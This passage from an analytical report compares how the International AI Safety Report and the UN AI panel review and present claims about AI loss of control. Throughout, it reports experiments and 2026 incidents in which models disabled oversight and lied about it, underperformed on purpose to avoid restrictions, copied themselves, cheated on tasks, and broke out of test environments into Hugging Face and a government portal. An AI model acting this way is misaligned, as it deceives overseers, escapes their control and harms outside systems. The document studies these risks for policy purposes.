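1. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects.
2. The Expert Advisory Panel, 24 Senior Advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil-society organisations read a combined draft.

The writers and the chair then took up the comments "where appropriate". The acknowledgements also thank about 70 informal reviewers by name.

Some of these reviewers had ties to the report. Five of the civil-society organisations also employed people on the writing team, including SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute. A few of the informal reviewers had helped write earlier editions. They could still catch errors, but they were less likely to question the whole approach than reviewers without such ties.

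Bengio excluded private-sector input from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, though Japan's nominee to the advisory panel worked for Sony. He then invited companies to submit evidence, since they had driven most of the recent progress in AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, was listed as a reviewer in 2025 but not in 2026.

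The argument for letting AI companies review the International AI Safety Report is the same as the argument for including engineers on the ozone treaty's technology panel, though the companies have less power than those engineers because they can only comment. But the report lists its reviewers without printing their comments or the writers' replies. If OpenAI asked for a softer sentence about its safeguards and got it, nobody outside the process could find out. The account of the procedure also doesn't mention anyone like the IPCC's review editors.

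### Sceptics and a missing government

The International AI Safety Report's contributors include prominent people who doubt that AI will transform society quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are Princeton computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology, likely to change society over decades. The economist Daron Acemoglu, another Senior Adviser, has estimated that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years. The Senior Advisers also include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control.

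Inviting both sides is clearly better than inviting one, and it makes gross exaggeration less likely. But contributors' names on the report are weak evidence that they agree with it. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views, and the 2024 rules gave neither Narayanan nor Kapoor a right to add a note. The published text would look much the same to an outsider whether they had won or lost an argument about the pace of progress.

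The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* does not list the United States among the countries on its advisory panel. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce represented the country for the first two editions, and the UK government's page for the report still listed a lawyer from the same department in July 2025. The 2026 list includes the other 29 countries and all three international organisations from that page. Bengio and colleagues give no reason for the omission. They refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a figure that is now correct only if it includes the organisations.

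The report has probably lost little expertise as a result, because American academics and companies still took part. The greater loss is political, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home and no official nominee now does that in Washington. That matters because the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to an estimate that the UN AI panel cites.

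### How uncertain the findings are

Neither the 2024 rules nor the 2026 edition's account of its methods assigns probabilities to words such as "likely" or "plausible". The 2026 summary calls it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down or stop, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. These outcomes would call for very different preparations, but a minister could read "plausible" as meaning a 5% chance of dramatic acceleration or a 50% one.

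The interim edition reported that experts disagreed about how likely the gravest dangers were and when they might happen. It didn't show how far apart the experts were, but it did explain part of the disagreement. Experts differ about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those measures will work. This explanation is more helpful than the IPCC's bare "no consensus" on the ice sheets in 2007, because an official who learns that two experts differ mainly over the effectiveness of safeguards knows what to investigate.

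The 2026 edition draws on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, to offer "more specific scenarios and forecasts". Scenarios have the same strengths and faults as the IPCC's storylines, but anyone can later score a forecast that gives a number and a date. If the next editions publish those scores, including the bad ones, readers will start to learn how reliable the forecasts are.

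Bengio also wrote in the interim edition that the next one should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a study was, given its methods. That would give readers some of the information that the IPCC's evidence ratings provide, but unless the writers define their terms, two chapters may use the same word for studies of very different strength.

### Keeping up between editions

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024 and published at the end of January. It was already out of date by then, because OpenAI had since announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier system on several of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

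Bengio added a signed note at the front. He wrote that OpenAI's o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought was out of reach until recently. He said readers should therefore bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the report's risk assessments. OpenAI had not released the model, and nobody outside the company had evidence about how it would perform in real use, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

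The note was a sensible way to handle the problem, and its admission is valuable because assessment bodies rarely publish their leaders' mistaken expectations. However, the note depended on results that OpenAI had chosen to share. It was also the chair's own text, and it doesn't mention any review. Bengio was cautious by choice, and no rule would have stopped a chair who wanted to use a last-minute note to make AI look more alarming than the evidence allowed.

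An annual report would soon be out of date, so the team began publishing shorter reports. It published two between the first and second full editions, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) again listed the Expert Advisory Panel among the contributors and described its role as "technical feedback only".

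The aim of the updates, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, was to give decision-makers timely information before the next full edition. But readers waited more than eight months for the first update, and both appeared within four months of the edition that replaced them, which came out on 3 February 2026. An update could help more if a significant event triggered it, as o3 triggered the chair's note.

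### The UN AI panel

The UN AI panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN member states adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website. Member states appointed its 40 members from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. They serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Two are from China and two are from the United States, although the AI Safety Report no longer lists an American nominee.

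The UN panel's mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but only outside the military domain. This leaves out autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command. The restriction will also be awkward to apply, because an AI agent that can break into a company's computers for a criminal can do the same for an army. The panel could fully assess that ability but not report on its use by armies, which are among its most likely users.

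The UN panel had no procedures of its own when it first met on 3 March 2026. Guterres told the members that within a few months they would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They met in person in Madrid in April and released the preliminary report on 1 July, five days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel had 17 weeks for all of this work, whereas the IPCC gives its outside reviewers eight weeks for a first draft alone.

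The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its first report as a preliminary assessment that it will update as the evidence changes. The report covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The pages that explain who is responsible for the report list no outside reviewers. This may be excusable in a first report written quickly, but it makes the review procedure for the full report in 2027 more important.

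### Broad consensus among 40 people

According to its disclaimer, the panel's report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

The disclaimer accurately reflects the limits of agreement among 40 people from different disciplines, but it makes each finding hard to weigh. All but one member might support the statement that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and only 25 might support another statement a page later, yet both would appear under the same disclaimer.

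The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues argue that it smoothed over the disagreements. They want it to publish how it defines consensus, how it handles minority positions, and records of its deliberations, and to adopt calibrated language. They also find it inconsistent that the panel warns that AI companies do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Companies often have the only data, so the panel can hardly avoid using it, but it could at least mark such sources, as the interim edition of the AI Safety Report did.

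Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a way to record dissent. An expert committee would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, a power meant to win political support.

The footnotes were a good idea, but the amendments would have been riskier because they would have let a political majority rewrite a scientific finding. A two-thirds rule would at least have prevented one or two countries from getting a passage cut, as they could at the IPCC in Berlin. Under the system the UN adopted, the findings need no political approval, but no outside group has a recognised right to object in print.

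Tucker and colleagues also doubt the panel's independence from the UN and its donors. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the work, but the report doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. The panel's secretariat is in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. In September the panel answered part of this criticism, saying that the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work and that the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. This is reassuring if true, but the panel's statement is the only evidence outsiders have.

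### The brief on loss of control

Between annual reports, the panel issues thematic briefs on new developments. It released the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026. The brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

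The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes two lessons. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones.

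According to the release, the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That position is careful, but the release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to draw mainly from one incident.

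The brief also defines its central term, loss of control, more broadly than the AI Safety Report does. It includes any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, while the report includes only situations in which nobody can readily regain control. An agent that ignores instructions for two days before engineers shut it down might meet the brief's definition but not the report's. An official who reads in both documents that the risk of loss of control is rising could wrongly think that two bodies had confirmed the same danger.

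Governments had the brief within the same season as the incident, which is impressively fast. However, the release mentions no outside review. A fast assessment of a single event needs outside review more than a slow survey of a large literature does, because fewer independent studies are available to correct a mistake.

### People who serve both bodies

Bengio is one of several people who link the two assessments. Five of the UN panel's 40 members have also worked on the AI Safety Report, and so has the official who coordinates the panel's secretariat.

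| Person | Role in the AI Safety Report | Role at the UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Co-chair |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser for all three editions | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser in 2025 and 2026 | Member |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer in 2024 and 2025 | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel | Member |
| Amandeep Gill | The UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel | Coordinates the secretariat |

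The UN panel's preliminary report also cites the AI Safety Report's first key update. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the risk that policymakers will act badly if they move before the evidence is in and too late if they wait for it.

Some overlap is inevitable, since few scientists know the subject well and governments choose people with experience. It also helps, because the second body can avoid repeating the first one's mistakes. But when the UN panel repeats a conclusion of the AI Safety Report, outsiders need to know whether the other 35 members examined it for themselves, and the panel doesn't publish its deliberations.

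The two bodies have also begun to divide the subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel, which has the wider mandate. This makes sense only if the panel covers what the AI Safety Report dropped. If the panel's full report in 2027 keeps the emphasis that Tucker and colleagues criticised in its preliminary report, both bodies will have covered catastrophe in detail, but neither will have covered bias and privacy in much detail.

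## Which procedural markers AI risk claims meet and which they lack

The AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel warn that people could lose control of AI systems. Nobody has seen this happen on a catastrophic scale, and experts disagree about whether it ever could. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on how the two bodies produced and presented the claim when judging whether to believe it.

### Loss of control in the AI Safety Report

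In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues don't predict that loss of control will happen. They argue that it would require three things at once:

- Capability: a system can hide its actions, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it.
- Propensity: it tends to use those abilities against the intentions of the people responsible for it.
- Opportunity: someone has deployed it where it has enough access and permissions to do harm.

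Most of the evidence Bengio and colleagues cite comes from laboratory experiments. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape control, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether future systems would acquire those abilities and use them to escape.

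They write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". They cite six works for the view that even human extinction is plausible, and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how it will be deployed, but they don't give a probability or estimate how many experts hold each view.

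| Marker | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| External review | Partly met | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil-society groups read drafts, but outsiders can't see their comments or the replies |
| Calibrated language | Missing | Words such as "plausible" have no defined probability |
| Recorded dissent | Partly met | The text gives both views and the reasons for them, but not how the contributors divided |
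| Government acceptance | Missing | Governments nominated advisers, but none endorsed the findings |
| Comparison with measurements | Partly met | Tests and incidents bear on capability, propensity and opportunity, but not on whether people could regain control |
| Independent repetition | Partly met | Several groups have found similar behaviour in different models, but nobody can repeat the whole scenario |

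British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the report. Neither foreword mentions loss of control, so they are weak evidence even of political support for this claim.

### Why the claim has no probability

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor's parts might fail, estimate the chance of each and combine the results, as an American study did in 1975. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything.

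The writers could still have broken the claim into steps and asked experts about each. Suppose loss of control requires capability, propensity, opportunity and then a failure to regain control. To use invented numbers, an expert who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with about 6% overall, while one who gives each step 10% ends up with 0.01%, 625 times lower. Moderate disagreements about the steps can therefore produce a much larger one about the outcome. Publishing experts' estimates for each step would show where they disagree most.

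The IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement don't require probabilities. The claim that AI agents sometimes break explicit instructions would probably get "robust evidence" and "high agreement", while the claim that future agents could permanently escape control would get "limited evidence" and "low agreement". Adding such ratings would take a few words per finding.

### The incidents of 2026

The report covers research published before December 2025, and the most striking incidents came later. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines 22 incidents disclosed between January 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents did, or tried to do, something their operators had not authorised. In 20 of them, the agents had some effect outside the permitted scope. Only one happened in ordinary use, and the rest during testing or training.

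In the largest incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. In another, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, and the company didn't detect it until 11 August. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or got caught, a reassurance that was soon out of date.

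The incidents are good evidence that agents can overstep their limits outside a simulation. They are weaker evidence about how strongly agents tend to do so, because the result also depends on the environment. Bouke separates the two:

Chance of escape per attempt = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

In one study he cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment blocked half of the runs with attempts. In another, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Incident reports rarely allow this calculation because companies describe the attempt that worked without counting those that failed. Nineteen of the 22 incidents involved open network access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

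Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN panel, in its brief on the Hugging Face incident, mistook a failure of corporate oversight for a technical mystery. The brief does list failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Better isolation might have stopped these agents, but the lack of it does not explain why they tried to get out. Without a count of blocked attempts, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

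Many of OpenAI's agents were also working on impossible tasks. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. Bouke also describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and tried seven more times to give up. Some behavior that looks like a propensity to escape may therefore occur because agents have no way to stop.

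Bouke's paper is a single-author preprint, though it reports a second, blind coding of the main answers for every incident.

### What nobody has measured

None of this shows whether people could become unable to regain control. Bouke counts any effect outside the permitted scope as an escape, and he didn't assess how hard it was to end each incident. In the UN panel's press release, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all "come together" that summer in a real system. But people stopped the agents. Either those three conditions are not enough for loss of control, or the agents were much less capable than the systems described in the AI Safety Report. The second explanation seems better, since those systems would be able to defeat attempts to stop them.

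Capability is easier to track. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. But a system that can write software for a week without help may not be able to evade engineers for that long.

Test results are also hard to extend to longer periods. In an example from Bouke, an agent makes up to ten attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of escape, the agent has about a 9% chance of escaping before it finishes or runs out of attempts. If both chances are 10%, the figure is about 45%. Each attempt is as likely to end in escape as in success in both cases, but the overall chance of escape is very different. A single escape rate from a short test is therefore a poor guide to how likely an agent is to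 escape if it runs for weeks. None of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited reported everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over time.

Researchers could test the claim about loss of control more directly by measuring how long a prepared team needs to regain control of an agent, and repeating the exercise with each new model. If the time kept rising, that would be a warning sign before a catastrophe, much as chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere was a sign that CFCs were destroying ozone.

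### Four other kinds of document

People also cite other kinds of documents as evidence that AI could escape control, or that it won't. The table compares the AI Safety Report with one example of each: the UN panel's July report, Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a Pew Research Center survey of experts. A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the tests it has run on that model.

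| Marker | AI Safety Report | UN panel's report | System card | Open letter | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review | Partly met | Missing | Missing | Missing | At most, of its methods |
| Calibrated language | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Recorded dissent | Partly met | Missing | Missing | Missing | Met |
| Government acceptance | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
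| Comparison with measurements | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Missing | Missing |
| Independent repetition | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Missing | At most, of the opinions |

The UN panel makes the narrower claim that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. This is easier to check, because anyone could refute it by producing such a method. But the panel also warns in its summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, without mentioning the experts who find such outcomes implausible.

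The Claude 4 system card is much closer to the raw evidence. According to Bouke, it describes a test in which the model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative, although nothing left the test environment. Publishing this embarrassing result makes the card more believable. The card also includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version of one of the models, but Anthropic still decided what to test and what to publish.

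Passing a company's tests doesn't prove that a model is safe. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) quote the UK AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify safety. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds isn't necessarily dangerous. The first claim now looks weaker, because some models recognise tests and can score lower when a high score would lead to restrictions on them.

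### Signatures and surveys

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, which asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also raised propaganda and the loss of jobs, so a signature doesn't show which danger persuaded the signer. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 1% could have signed for the same reason as someone who put it at 50%. Like other petitions, the letter is evidence only of what its signatories thought, but it helped bring the subject to governments' attention.

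Surveys can also count the people who disagree. The Pew survey found that 56% of experts, but only 17% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on the latest report of AI100, a long-running Stanford-based study of AI. This doesn't settle whether people could lose control of AI, because an expert could expect it to do more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe.

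More specific questions can also produce inconsistent estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents how likely an inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the estimates evidently depended on the wording.

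Assessment authors are supposed to read the evidence, give reasons and answer objections, none of which survey respondents have to do. A reader who doubts an assessment's conclusion can look for the weak step in the reasoning. A survey therefore works best as one input to an assessment, whose authors can investigate why the respondents differ.

### Agreement between the AI bodies

The UN panel's agreement with the AI Safety Report is only partly independent repetition, because Bengio and several others contributed to both, and both rely on many of the same studies. By Goldman's test for a second expert, this overlap makes the agreement weaker evidence.

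The AI100 report, published in November 2026, has a different chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Its panel concluded that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). This is a more independent opinion, but the report also discusses the Hugging Face break-in, which counts as only one piece of evidence even though both bodies cite it.

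Experiments can share a source of error too. Three of the incidents in Bouke's audit involved models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, but all three happened in evaluations involving the same testing firm, Irregular, and in each the intended target overlapped with a real system. A fault in how the tests were set up could explain much of what the incidents have in common, so they may not be independent repetitions by three companies.

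### Synthesis and consensus

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. He considers the AI Safety Report the best available synthesis, but thinks no established body forms scientific consensus on AI policy. If he is right, it is unfair to fault the report for leaving the disagreement about loss of control unresolved, because resolving it was not part of the report's purpose.

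This defence is fair on that point, but it doesn't excuse the lack of published review comments and defined uncertainty terms, since neither requires consensus.

The UN panel, formed after Bommasani wrote, is one possible exception, but it claims a broad consensus among its 40 members, which is much less than a consensus of the field. Another possible exception is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls for progress on matters such as sandboxing, the isolation of AI agents from outside systems. But people can agree that agents need better sandboxes while disagreeing completely about the chance of catastrophe. The gap Bommasani identified therefore remains for the question of how likely loss of control is.

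He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, should fill it. NeurIPS already uses OpenReview, a website that can publish reviewers' comments, so it could supply the open review record that both AI bodies lack. He acknowledges that the conference depends on AI industry money, but thinks it could manage the conflict of interest.

Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts could fragment a consensus. That conflicts with the case for independent repetition, since bodies that coordinate on a single view can't check each other. While the evidence on loss of control is so limited, separate bodies seem more useful than a consensus.

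### Involving governments without slowing the work

Some people want governments to have a larger role, partly because governments are more likely to act on a report they have approved. On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel released its brief, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The declaration is a political commitment, not acceptance of the brief's findings. Acceptance would be better evidence from governments with a reason to object, such as those of the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are.

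The Oxford proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would provide government acceptance and some recorded dissent through two-thirds votes and dissenting footnotes. Its advisory council of 40 states would have to approve each annual report. Groups representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed.

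The experts drafting the report would have no right to record their dissent. They would work by consensus and follow a norm of including all "credible" positions. A member who thought loss of control was implausible would have to persuade colleagues that this view was credible, much as a dissenting IPCC author depends on the lead authors. Giving each expert the right to a signed footnote would fix this without giving governments more power.

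Critics of the IPCC's model worry that a similar process for AI would be too slow or too cautious. Governments argued at length over the timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment, and the evidence on AI agents changed considerably within months of the AI Safety Report's publication. Morse and her colleagues chose majority voting partly to allow a yearly cycle. Excessive caution is harder to fix by voting, because a majority can also prefer to leave out an extreme possibility, as the IPCC did with the ice sheets.

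Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models. One method they compare is a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each step depends on earlier ones and recalculates the result when new evidence arrives. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, experts could have revised their estimate of how likely an agent was to break out of a test, instead of waiting for the next annual report.

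This would supply the probabilities that the AI Safety Report lacks and keep attention on unlikely disasters. But many of the inputs would be expert guesses, so the organisers would have to publish the experts' reasons, as with any expert elicitation. Governments could accept the method and the annual report, and leave the updates to the scientists.

### Better records and outside access

Developers and researchers could improve the comparison of risk claims with measurements by keeping better records. Bouke found that only 26 of the 102 evaluations had released any step-by-step logs, and only 11 fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. Most also did not distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed. A common reporting standard would let other teams check the results and compare models.

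Giving outsiders access to AI companies would help them repeat the companies' findings independently. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company. They might see unreleased models and the failed attempts that incident reports leave out. Their findings would be much stronger evidence if they could publish without the company's permission.
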